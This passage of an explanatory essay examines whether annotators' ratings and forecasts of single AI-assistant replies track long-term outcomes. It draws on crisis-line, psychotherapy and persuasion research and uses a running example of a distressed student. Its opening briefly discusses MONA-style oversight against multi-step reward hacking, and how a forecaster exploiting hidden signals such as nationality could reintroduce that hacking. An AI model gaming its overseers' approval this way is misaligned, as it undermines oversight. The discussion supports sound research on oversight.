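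Defenders have other answers that apply to ordinary conversations. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, and to combine MONA with methods that help people judge AI outputs. Because training doesn't have to happen during the conversation, overseers could also take time to commission research or consult a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But a better forecaster can reintroduce the original problem. Traders betting on the loan decisions might notice the hidden signals of nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the predicted reward was high.

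The method also needs forecasts that are better than chance. If annotators' scores had no relation to *Q*, training would give the student a reply no better than one picked at random. Defenders reply that judging a plan is easier than making one, and that later steps can correct many mistakes. A comment on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post *MONA* gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a mistaken click on the menu, but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. The comment therefore recommends showing overseers the immediate result of each action. In a conversation, that result would be the student's next message. If none came, the overseer would at least know that she had closed the window, but her leaving, unlike a wrong click, might be impossible to undo.

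Ought describes a compromise in which people first pick several actions that look about equally good in advance, and the choice among them then depends on their predicted long-term results. Annotators might approve both questions to the student, and data on earlier conversations could favour the gentler one. They would probably also approve the sympathetic question about which parent she fears. The compromise would then prevent the scare only if they rejected the later message about universities writing to families.

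## How much a single reply can change the outcome

Even perfect forecasts of how much each reply helps would agree only weakly with outcomes if the replies made little difference. If the student's decision to tell her parents depends mostly on her parents, her nerves and the coming week, someone could know exactly how much each reply helps and still have little idea what she will do. Sceptics treat weak agreement as a sign that people forecast badly, but judging annotators by a correlation requires knowing how high it could have been.

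### The highest correlation a forecast can reach

Suppose an assistant can send either of two replies at the same point in a conversation and sends each equally often. After one reply, 45% of conversations end well, and after the other, 55%. A perfect forecaster, who knows *Q* exactly, gives every conversation a score of 0.45 or 0.55. These scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, while the outcomes (1 for a good ending, 0 for a bad one) have a standard deviation of 0.5. No forecast based on the history and the reply can correlate with the outcomes more strongly than

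SD(*Q*) / SD(*Y*) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

The choice of reply accounts for only 1% of the variance in outcomes, but the better reply leads to 550 good endings per 1,000 conversations and the worse one to 450. Rosenthal (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, recommended translating correlations into success rates this way because the rates are easier to understand. For example, a correlation of 0.32 becomes success rates of 34% and 66%.

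Pairwise accuracy also has a ceiling if the test uses actual endings instead of *Q*. If we compare one conversation with each reply, and exactly one of them ended well, it will be the one with the better reply only 60% of the time. A forecaster that always picked the better reply would therefore score 60%.

Larger differences between replies raise the highest correlation a forecaster could reach by less than one might expect. In the table of invented numbers at the start, the student's chance of telling her parents ranged from 0.30 after the study tips to 0.60 after the gentle question. If the assistant sent the four replies equally often, a perfect forecaster's scores would correlate only 0.24 with whether students told their parents.

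People find this hard to believe even when they know statistics. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated that differences in skill between major-league baseball players explain about a third of 1% of the variance in whether a player gets a hit in a single turn at bat. The median guess among 61 staff and graduate students in Yale's psychology department was 25%. Skill matters in baseball because its effects accumulate. On Abelson's figures, it would explain about 60% of the variance in players' batting averages over 500 turns.

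The effects of a preference that an assistant learns in training also add up across a great many conversations. A developer can therefore benefit from a forecast that is nearly useless for predicting what one student will do.

For replies to the same history, a rating's correlation with outcomes equals its correlation with *Q* multiplied by the ceiling. If annotators' scores correlate 0.05 with outcomes, their correlation with *Q* is a respectable 0.5 if the ceiling is 0.1, but only 0.1 if the ceiling is 0.5. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) uses "completeness" for how close a theory comes to the best achievable prediction. By that standard, 55% accuracy is very good for predicting the direction of a share price but very poor for predicting the movement of a planet.

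A low ceiling on predictability doesn't explain every poor forecast. The questionnaire rule identified most of the clients whom Hannan's therapists missed, so those clients' outcomes were partly predictable from the questionnaire scores. Any estimated ceiling applies only to the information the forecaster has. A friend who knew how the student's parents had taken bad news before could predict better than someone who made perfect use of the transcript alone. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that nobody can establish how predictable an open, changing system is, because new kinds of data may always improve the forecasts.

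### Predicting the person instead of the reply

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Even with unusually rich data, their best models explained less than half of the variance. They also describe an earlier model whose predictions were almost exactly right on average but explained about a third of the variance between individual posts. Forecasts that use a post's first few hours are more accurate, but they don't help anyone write a more successful post. Martin and colleagues point out that these forecasts work because early success tends to continue.

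An annotator who reads a long history before rating a reply has a similar advantage. Suppose half the students who write to an assistant are fairly steady and half are badly distressed. The steady students tell their parents 75% of the time after one reply and 85% of the time after the other. The distressed students do so 15% and 25% of the time. The assistant sends each group both replies equally often, so the average success rates are again 45% and 55%.

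| What the forecaster knows | Correlation with outcomes |
|---|---|
| Which students are distressed, but nothing about the replies | 0.60 |
| Which reply is better, but nothing about the students | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.61 |

A forecaster who knew nothing about the replies would score almost as well as a perfect one. High correlations across many different conversations and good scores in the forecasting game are therefore poor evidence that annotators can choose between replies.

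### Pivotal moments

A reply can affect the outcome more at some points in a conversation than at others. In *Hanging in the Balance*, Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025) looked for these points in conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American service where volunteers counsel people in crisis by text message. The outcome was whether the texter, the person seeking help, abandoned the conversation.

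Their method starts much like the waiting rule for online arguments. When the counsellor is about to answer, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 of the service's conversations writes ten possible replies, and a second model estimates the chance that the texter will leave after each one. The researchers then take the variance of the ten estimates:

PIV = Var[P(texter leaves | history, simulated reply)].

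A moment is pivotal if this variance is high. PIV is the variance of *Q* among likely replies to one history, with *Q* estimated by a model, so it also gives a ceiling on the correlation between ratings of a single reply and the outcome. If the average chance of leaving is 50% and the ten estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the ceiling is 0.1. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it is 0.4.

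How much a reply can change the outcome is different from how varied the possible replies are. People give many different answers when asked their name, but the answer seldom changes how a conversation ends. Pivotal moments aren't necessarily the most severe ones either. A text reporting a huge panic attack at work scored low, perhaps because most counsellors would respond in much the same way. Messages in which texters said they didn't know what to do, asked for advice or disclosed something significant tended to score high. Late in one conversation that ended badly, a texter's exasperated message that they had already tried everything scored low, perhaps because by then no likely reply would have helped much.

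The researchers applied the method to 1,000 conversations, half of which ended with the texter leaving and half with the texter rating the counsellor as helpful. The forecasting model was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counsellors took 7.5 seconds longer to answer at the most pivotal tenth of moments than at the least pivotal tenth (102.0 seconds against 94.5), though their replies weren't significantly longer. Ranking moments by the variety of possible replies instead gave a difference of only 2 seconds, which could be chance.

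Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also compared two estimates of the chance that the texter would leave, one made before the counsellor's actual reply and one made after the texter had answered it. The estimate changed much more at pivotal moments than at other moments, rising about as often as it fell. Counsellors' replies at pivotal moments lowered the estimate more often in conversations that ended well than in those that ended with the texter leaving.

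This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the variance comes from a model and not from experiments that sent different replies at the same moment. The same forecasting model both picked out the pivotal moments and measured the changes of course. If its forecasts shift too much after certain kinds of message, those moments will be classed as pivotal and will also show large changes. The response times are independent of the model, but a difference of 8% is modest, and counsellors may take longer over any message that is awkward to answer. One of the researchers also judged which of two moments was more pivotal, and agreed with the model in 16 of 20 pairs. Because the simulated replies resemble what counsellors usually write, the method can miss moments when an unusual reply would have changed the outcome.

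Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) later tested, in *Adapting from Downturns*, whether such moments help to explain how counsellors improve. In conversations that had ended badly, they located the reply after which the forecast worsened most. They then had a language model describe how each counsellor's handling of similar moments changed later in their career. A classifier using these descriptions could tell counsellors who had improved from those who hadn't with 59.2% accuracy, compared with 55.7% when the researchers used random moments from the same kind of conversation. The difference amounts to about ten of the roughly 300 counsellors in the test, so it could easily be luck.

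### Why logs can't isolate the effect of a reply

The forecasting models learned from logs of what counsellors and texters wrote. Counsellors choose their words to suit the person, and that person's situation also affects how the conversation ends. A kind of reply may therefore come before bad endings without causing them, as with blunt questions on Wikipedia.

An invented log of 1,000 students shows how misleading this can be. The assistant soothes most of the steady students and asks most of the distressed ones a hard question. The table shows how many told their parents.

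| Students | After the soothing reply | After the hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 280 of 400 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Distressed | 30 of 100 (30%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All | 310 of 500 (62%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |

The hard question is better for both groups by 10 points, yet it looks worse by 14 across the whole log. Statisticians call this confounding. A forecasting model that couldn't tell the groups apart would learn to predict better outcomes for the soothing reply.

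Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, found that Crisis Text Line counsellors used more positive language in conversations that texters rated as helpful. The texters may explain this pattern, because a counsellor can more easily sound positive with someone who is friendly and already feeling better, just as people say "you're welcome" mostly after someone has thanked them. Giving more conversations to cheerful counsellors therefore might not make more conversations helpful.

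The researchers studied 4,861 counsellors who had each taken at least 80 conversations, and tried to remove two sources of bias. Texters have different problems at different hours, so the researchers compared only counsellors on the same shift, where the service assigns texters more or less at random. Counsellors also react to each texter, so the researchers measured each counsellor's habits in one half of their conversations and the outcomes in the other half.

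With both corrections, positive language was no longer a useful sign of a good counsellor. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that the original link may have reflected texters who were easier to help from the start. A link between longer conversations and proper endings also largely disappeared, since an abandoned conversation is shorter by definition. Writing longer messages and echoing the texter's words remained promising signs of better ratings. However, a model using all the measured habits to predict which of two counsellors would get better ratings on a shift was right only 56.6% of the time. For proper endings, its accuracy was 50.8%.

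These corrections help a service decide which counsellors should take more conversations, but they don't show what would happen if a counsellor changed a reply. The researchers warn that telling counsellors to write more might achieve nothing, because length may only be a sign of something harder to measure, such as eloquence.

Confounding can also make useful replies look harmful. In *Therapist-patient correspondence in internet-based CBT for chronic pain*, a study of written cognitive behavioural therapy, patients who improved substantially had received fewer of the therapist behaviours that the researchers counted, probably because therapists wrote more to patients who needed more help. Logs of AI use can also be confounded when people choose which model to use. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) points out that the same user characteristics can influence both that choice and how the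 user judges the output.

### Four effects and what randomization identifies

Randomized experiments remove confounding only for whatever the researcher randomizes. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, give the example of a chatbot told to be rude. A therapist might calm the exchange within a few messages, while an internet troll would trade insults with the chatbot. Both were randomly assigned to the rude chatbot, but they helped create very different conversations. If the troll trusts democracy less afterward, the cause could be the rudeness or whatever made him a troll.

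Fresh and Shin therefore distinguish several effects that researchers often run together. Four of them matter most for evaluating assistants. (A policy here is the rule by which a system produces its replies, including its training and instructions.)

| Effect of | Comparison | What randomization identifies |
|---|---|---|
| An opening message | Two first messages, after which the conversation runs freely | The average effect of one opening text over the other |
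| A later message | Two replies to the same history | The average effect at the points where chance picked the reply |
| A policy | Two systems, each used throughout | The average effect of deploying one system instead of the other |
| A whole conversation | Two complete transcripts | Nothing directly, because the user writes part of the transcript |

The opening-message effect applies only when the system speaks first. The student wrote first, so even the assistant's first reply to her counts as a later message, and its effect is the difference in *Q* between two replies. To measure it, the assistant could prepare both replies and send one at random. Each student can receive only one, so the experiment gives an average over many students. Fresh and Shin call this a local effect because it covers only the points where the researcher intervened. If the experiment randomized replies only when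 students mentioned an exam, the result might not hold for students who write about a break-up.

Without such an experiment, researchers would have to compare conversations that have the same history but different replies. Fresh and Shin argue that hidden traits of the user could bias even this comparison. That is plausible when a human writes the replies, since a counsellor may react to things the transcript leaves out. An AI assistant can react only to the input it receives. If the developer has recorded all of that input, any remaining variation in the reply comes from random sampling, and two students with identical histories can be compared fairly. But after a few messages, hardly any two histories are identical. Researchers could group similar histories instead, for example by how upset the student sounds, but students in the same group may still differ in ways that affected both the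 reply and the outcome.

Randomizing messages also doesn't show which feature of a message caused the difference. If students do better after the gentle question than after the soothing reply, the reason could be the question mark, the length or the mention of her parents. Fresh and Shin call this bundling. An annotator who concluded that "questions help" would be going beyond what the experiment tested, unless the researchers had tried many questions that differed in other ways.

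Policy effects are the easiest of these to measure for AI systems, provided each system stays the same during the test and doesn't use what it learns from one user in its replies to another. OpenAI compared policies this way in its A/B tests of the GPT-4o update. A policy can have a larger effect than any one reply because it shapes every message. It can also cancel the benefit of a good reply, for instance by asking one well-judged question and then four more that drive the student away. Adding up the effects of single messages therefore doesn't give the effect of a policy.

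Even a policy may be a poor guide to how a single conversation turns out. Nguyen, Olson and colleagues measured how consistently human counsellors, who are policies of a sort, differ in their results. An AI judge scored how well each conversation ended, from 1 to 5. Counsellors' average scores over 25 conversations correlated 0.45 with their averages over another 25. By the standard formula for combining repeated measurements, this implies that differences between counsellors account for only about 3% of the variance between single conversations, and part of that may come from the shifts they choose. A counsellor's usual performance can therefore correlate at most about 0.18 with the outcome of a single conversation. Most of the variance comes from something other than the counsellor's usual way of working. A single reply could still account for more than 3%, since the same counsellor writes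 both good and bad replies.

A policy's average effect can also hide harm to some users. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logs from an AI health coach to estimate how alternative policies would have performed, giving more weight to logged decisions that the alternative policy would have made more often. Using the coach's tools heavily with everyone had the best average result. But it harmed users with low literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, while it helped those with high literacy and low confidence. An annotator who knew only the average would choose the wrong policy for the users it harmed.

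### Where a forecast is worth asking for

A fair test of forecast ratings measures how well they correlate with outcomes in conversations where the reply was chosen at random, then compares that correlation with the ceiling for those replies. The same experiment can also estimate the ceiling, although detecting small differences takes many conversations. If the test mixes different histories, annotators also have to predict outcomes better than a forecaster who has read only the history. Otherwise they may get credit for recognizing which students are in trouble rather than for judging the reply.

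Experiments on simulated users are cheaper, but the comparison may not be fair. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that such an experiment can amount to an observational study. Changing the assistant's reply may also change what sort of person the model simulates, so the two groups of simulated users might differ in more than the reply they received.

A forecast is more valuable when the replies differ more in *Q*. Suppose annotators pick the better of two replies 60% of the time. Following them instead of tossing a coin gives 20 more good endings per 1,000 conversations if the replies differ by 20 percentage points, but only 2 more if they differ by 2 points. If annotators are equally accurate in both cases, an hour of their time produces ten times as many extra good endings when the gap is 20 points.

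Developers could therefore use a measure like PIV to find moments for annotators to forecast, and ask only for quality ratings elsewhere. Since no experiment has yet confirmed that the moments identified this way are pivotal, developers should also have annotators forecast at some random moments and check whether replies matter less there. Small differences still matter when an assistant sends nearly the same reply to millions of people, because a 2-point difference then affects tens of thousands of them. Replies that might do rare but serious harm also deserve attention, and ten simulated replies will probably not include them.

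The student's first message reveals a lie and a problem she can't see a way out of, much like the messages that scored as pivotal at Crisis Text Line. A forecast is probably more useful at that point than at the end of the conversation, when she thanks the assistant and says good night.

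## Whether ratings of therapists' words track clients' improvement

The closest human parallel to rating an assistant's replies is rating a therapist's. Trained observers score what a therapist says, and researchers compare the scores with clients' symptoms weeks or months later. The observers only rate quality, whereas Hannan's therapists had to predict which clients would get worse. The correlations range from almost zero to nearly 0.5, and much of that spread depends on how many replies and clients the researchers average together.

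### Answering a client on video

The most favourable evidence comes from the Facilitative Interpersonal Skills task, in which a therapist watches short videos of difficult clients and answers aloud at set points, as if the client were in the room. Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009, *Therapist Effects*) gave the task to therapists at a university counselling centre. Actors played four clients in two clips each. One client was angry and insisted that the therapist couldn't help, one hardly spoke, one deferred to the therapist on everything, and one was controlling and blamed other people. Two clinicians, who didn't know whose answers they were hearing, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and verbal fluency. The researchers combined these into one score per therapist and compared it with how fast the therapist's real clients improved on the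 45-item questionnaire that Hannan's study used.

The sample began with 25 therapists and 1,141 clients. Clients of higher-scoring therapists improved faster, with a correlation of 0.47 across therapists. Therapists' own ratings of their social skills did not predict improvement.

The correlation is imprecise, with a likely range of about 0.08 to 0.73, because it is based on only 24 therapists, after the researchers excluded one whose clients improved far more slowly than anyone else's. The difference for an individual client is small. Clients improved by about one point per session on average, and a therapist who scored one standard deviation higher than another could expect clients to improve by about 0.14 points more per session. Over the average of nine sessions, that adds up to a little over one point, far below the 14 points that count as a reliable change.

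About 77% of the outcome questionnaire scores also dated from before the therapist watched the clips, and therapists whose clients had been doing well may have answered with more confidence. Two later studies tested therapists before measuring outcomes. *A prospective study of therapist facilitative interpersonal skills* (McClintock, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) tested 44 trainees and found that their scores predicted how clients did in therapy more than a year later.

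*The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes the other study, a trial by Anderson's group. The researchers screened 56 doctoral students and chose 23 with high or low interpersonal skills. Eleven were training in clinical psychology, and twelve came from fields such as biology and had no clinical training. Each student saw clients for seven weekly sessions. Clients of the high scorers improved more, but clinical training made no significant difference. However, the researchers chose the students partly by a questionnaire about their social skills, so the difference in improvement can't be attributed to the clip scores alone.

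The advantage may also fade in longer treatments. *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and the relation to psychotherapy outcome* (Bentham, 2021) notes that high and low scorers in the study of trainees had nearly equal results when treatment lasted around 16 sessions.

These studies suggest that judges can learn something useful from a few minutes of a therapist's speech. But no real client heard the replies the judges scored. The task measures what kind of reply a therapist tends to give, so it can't show that any particular reply helped anyone.

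### Scoring real sessions

Bentham describes a 2011 study in which Uhlin applied the same scoring to 45 videotaped real sessions. Higher scores no longer predicted better outcomes, but they went with a better alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on what they are trying to do.

Uhlin had scored each client's third session, which may have contained few difficult moments. Bentham therefore chose 59 sessions from a British trial of two treatments for depression, all with clients who were recovering more slowly than expected. Two raters scored the recordings and agreed well on the sessions they both rated (0.79). After adjusting for factors such as age and type of treatment, the therapist's score explained only about 1% of the variance in symptoms a year after clients entered the trial. Clients whose therapists scored higher had slightly worse symptoms. But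 so many clients lacked follow-up data that the analysis covered at most 38. A study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.2 more than three times in four.

Far more studies have examined adherence, which is how closely a therapist follows the methods a treatment prescribes, and competence, which is how skilfully the therapist uses them. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 36 such studies, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber found an average correlation with outcome of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither significantly different from zero. By Rosenthal's method for converting correlations into success rates, a correlation of 0.07 means that about 53.5% of clients with the more competent therapists do well, compared with 46.5% of the others.

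*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated this work with 62 studies. Adherence still had no significant correlation with outcomes (0.06), but competence now had a small one (0.17). In the seven samples whose analysis accounted for similar results among clients of the same therapist, the correlation for competence was only 0.03. This suggests that therapists rated as more competent may do well partly for other reasons. But with 517 clients in those samples, the likely range for the correlation is −0.15 to 0.21, which includes 0.17.

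Competence ratings predict outcomes better for some treatments. Power and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of seven studies of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which competence correlated 0.24 with outcomes in general and 0.38 with outcomes for depression. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012), trained raters watched two sessions per patient and scored competence on a scale written for that treatment. Their scores predicted improvement on both outcome measures. Ratings may work better when the treatment has definite techniques and the raters know what good use of them looks like. Annotators who compare two replies to the student with the failed exams don't have comparable guidance.

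The scores may also understate how much competence matters. Power and colleagues point out that many of the studies were clinical trials, which train and supervise therapists until they work in much the same way. This similarity limits how strong the correlation can be, as it also does when the rated replies are alike.

### Empathy and who rates it

Ratings of empathy track clients' improvement more closely. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) combined 59 samples, totaling 3,599 clients, and found an average correlation of 0.31 between empathy and outcome, although results varied considerably between studies.

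In that meta-analysis, clients' and observers' ratings both predicted outcomes better than therapists' ratings of their own empathy. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which clients' ratings also predicted outcomes significantly better than those of observers, who are in the same position as an annotator.

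Clients' ratings may predict improvement better than observers' ratings because clients know whether they felt understood, while observers have to infer it. But part of the higher correlation could come from clients rating their therapist more kindly because they are already recovering, or from the same client often filling in both the empathy scale and the symptom questionnaire. The student's own rating of a reply is probably worth collecting, but the therapy data don't show how much better it would predict the outcome than an annotator's.

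An overall impression of empathy is also different from a single empathic remark. Therapists often reflect back what a client has said, for example by telling the student that she sounds frightened of disappointing her parents. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined 43 samples and found virtually no relation between such reflections and results, whether measured during the session, just after it or at the end of treatment. Elliott and colleagues conclude that timing, delivery and adjustment to the client's reaction are critical. An annotator can easily see that a reply contains a reflection, but knowing this is of almost no help in predicting the outcome.

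Other kinds of remarks show no consistent pattern either. The systematic review *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* reports both positive and negative correlations between what therapists said and how clients' symptoms changed.

### What the client says next

In studies of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy that draws out a client's own reasons for change, coders label every utterance in a recorded session. The labels record whether the therapist asked a question, reflected something back, affirmed the client or gave unrequested advice, and whether the client then spoke for change ("change talk"), against it ("sustain talk") or neither. If the student wrote that she can't keep lying to her parents, that would be change talk, while writing that they would never forgive her would be sustain talk.

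*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* applied this coding to 66 sessions with people who had schizophrenia, where change meant taking their medication. The table shows how often each kind of client response followed each of three kinds of therapist statement.

| Therapist's statement | Change talk | Sustain talk | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
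| Question about both sides | 36% | 19% | 45% |
| Question about not taking medication | 8% | 58% | 35% |
| Other | 7% | 6% | 87% |

The client's next remark is fairly predictable, but largely because the therapist's question sets the topic. A client asked about not taking medication will usually talk about not taking it. Replies were harder to predict when the therapist left the topic open. The researchers expected affirmations and reminders that the choice was the client's to bring out change talk, but about nine in ten of these statements led to a neutral answer.

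Change talk, meaning what clients say in favour of changing, is only a step towards the outcome. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2017), in *The long view of meta-analysis*, combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants to test whether therapists' speech is linked to clients' speech, and clients' speech to their later behaviour. According to the summary in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, therapists who used more of the recommended techniques heard much more change talk, but also more sustain talk, meaning what clients say against changing. Change talk's share of all talk for and against change predicted later behaviour, but the amount of change talk did not. More sustain talk went with slightly worse outcomes.

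The most encouraging statements may therefore be poor predictors of change. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study of 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs. The adolescents seldom said they didn't want to change or couldn't, but when they did, it strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later. Statements of commitment did not predict abstinence. If the student promised to tell her parents tomorrow, an annotator might count that as a success for the reply before it, even though the promise might be weak evidence that she will tell them.

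A rating of a reply may barely predict a client's later behaviour, even if it predicts the client's next message reasonably well and that message predicts the behaviour reasonably well. Suppose the rating correlates 0.3 with change talk in the next message, and change talk correlates 0.2 with behaviour a month later. If the reply affects behaviour only through that message, the rating will correlate just 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 with behaviour.

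Crisis lines offer a similar test over a single call. Brian Mishara and colleagues used silent monitoring, in which a researcher listens to calls without taking part and records what the helper does. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* notes that researchers have used this method to find out which helper behaviours and styles go with good outcomes. A live listener hears the caller's voice and the whole exchange, and so is much better placed to judge than an annotator. But if the same listener judges both the helper's warmth and the caller's mood, one judgement can influence the other.

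Longer-term evidence is scarce. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found 17 studies that measured outcomes after the call ended, usually between a week and four years later. Only four of them looked at how helpers responded, and only one of the 17 was a randomized trial. *Intervention among Suicidal Men* reports that an earlier review of 18 studies concluded that crisis lines can reduce the immediate risk of suicide during a call, but criticized the studies' designs and outcome measures. A caller who feels better by the end of a call may have benefited from the helper's words, or just from talking to somebody.

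### From a therapist's average to a single reply

The clip scores may predict better than scores from real sessions partly because of averaging. Each therapist's score combined eight answers, and each therapist's result combined an average of about 46 clients, so much of the luck in both cancelled out.

Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that differences between therapists account for about 9% of the variance in clients' outcomes. On that figure, a score that correlates 0.47 with therapists' usual results would correlate only 0.47 × √0.09 = 0.14 with the outcome of one client. Using a single answer lowers the correlation again. If a score based on *k* answers has reliability *R*, the reliability of one answer is

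*R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*).

If the score for all eight answers has a reliability of 0.80, the score for one answer has a reliability of 0.33. The one-answer score's correlation with any outcome is then √(0.33/0.80), or about 0.65, times the full score's correlation.

| Score based on | Outcome averaged over | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Eight answers | All the therapist's clients | 0.47 |
| Eight answers | One client | 0.14 |
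| One answer | One client | 0.09 |

The last figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a respectable correlation for therapists can shrink to almost nothing for a single reply. Better agreement between raters would not restore it, because raters can agree almost perfectly about one answer that is untypical of the therapist. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* cites a meta-analysis in which agreement on the clip task was already mostly between 0.80 and 0.95. The text-message version described in *Automatic rating of therapist facilitative interpersonal skills in text* is closer to an annotator's task, but it too has therapists answer eight messages and can average their scores. Such a test is better suited to comparing two assistants than to choosing between two replies to the student.

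The clips also show every therapist the same clients. In a real session, the score partly reflects the client, like the positive language at Crisis Text Line. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that, for this reason, raters need several sessions to judge a therapist's competence reliably. In Uhlin's study, scores from the clips and from real sessions correlated at only 0.49. Annotators who compare two replies to the same message have the same advantage as raters of the clips, because the student is the same for both replies. A developer loses it when comparing scores across different conversations.

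Therapists also adapt to their clients, so confounding by difficulty can hide the benefit of what they do, as in the invented log. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that skill is useless, but it also doesn't show that raters can recognize the reply that would help.

The best reply may also differ from one client to another. In an analysis that Bentham had not planned in advance, severely depressed clients improved more when the therapist had scored below average for interpersonal skill, while moderately depressed clients tended to do better with a therapist who had scored high. Some groups contained only a handful of people, so this pattern may be due to chance. If it is real, no fixed preference for warmth would suit everyone. An annotator would have to judge from the student's message whether she needs comfort or a question, and a form that gives points for warmth leaves no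 room for that judgment.

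## Whether ratings pick out the more persuasive message

Ratings of a therapist's words partly reflect the client. Persuasion researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning messages to readers. A message's actual effectiveness is how much it changes minds in such an experiment. Its perceived effectiveness is how persuasive people say it is or expect it to be. Comparing the two shows whether people can pick the more persuasive of two messages, which is close to what annotators do when they pick the better of two replies.

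### Forecasts by political professionals

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested 172 written messages on 21 political issues (*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, 2024). The messages came from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One message argued for legal cannabis by citing a poll in which 66% of Americans supported it (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024).

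The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions. They used the 67,215 resulting observations to estimate each message's effect. Next, 1,524 political practitioners made 22,763 predictions of those effects, and 21,247 members of the public made 63,442. Nine in ten of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

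The practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated how many minds the messages would change, and once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better. Stafford notes in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the experts also disagreed with one another, so they weren't all making the same mistake.

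The experiment may have understated the practitioners' skill, because it measured each message's effect with error. If the observations were split evenly among the 172 messages and one control group per issue, about 350 people read each message. A simple comparison of support between two messages would then have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Many real differences are probably smaller than that, so even someone who knew every true effect would often disagree with the measured order. But measurement error would only reduce an expert's apparent advantage, and the practitioners showed almost no advantage at all.

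Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages would compare with a baseline message. The forecasts correlated with the measured effects, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, though every group overestimated the effects. Seven messages are too few to show whether anyone can rank messages in general. Experts can also be more accurate just by expecting smaller effects, without knowing which message is best.

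The research on therapists suggested having people score the features of a message and using a formula to weight them. This has worked poorly for campaign advertising. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. They coded each ad for features that scholars and campaigners consider important, such as a negative tone, new facts or an appeal to anger. These features explained very little of the variation in the ads' effects, and some that were associated with stronger effects in 2018 no longer were in 2020.

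The ads did differ in how persuasive they were, though. In 2018 the average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points, and the ads' true effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A campaign could therefore gain a good deal by choosing well, but it needed an experiment to identify the better ads. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, campaigns benefited from spending over 10% of their media budgets on such experiments.

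### Ratings as a pretest

Health campaigns often choose between draft messages by asking members of the audience how persuasive each one is. In a 2018 review, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared these ratings with measured effects for 151 pairs of messages. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly different from chance. If the pairs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 66%, so ratings may help a little.

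The differences raters have to detect are small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found that the typical design choice has an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or success rates of 55% and 45% for the two versions of a message by Rosenthal's conversion. The version that works better on average also does worse in some cases. If 100 people read each of two messages that differ by this much, an experiment will rank them in the wrong order about 8% of the time. A rater who picks the better message 60% of the time will therefore appear to be right 58% of the time. Errors in the experiments thus explain little of the raters' poor record, unless most of the true differences were even smaller.

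In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated many short messages about COVID-19, and several scored significantly higher than a standard public health message. The researchers then tested four messages by randomly assigning people to read different ones. All four increased people's intentions to follow the guidelines compared with reading nothing, but none consistently beat the standard message across three studies.

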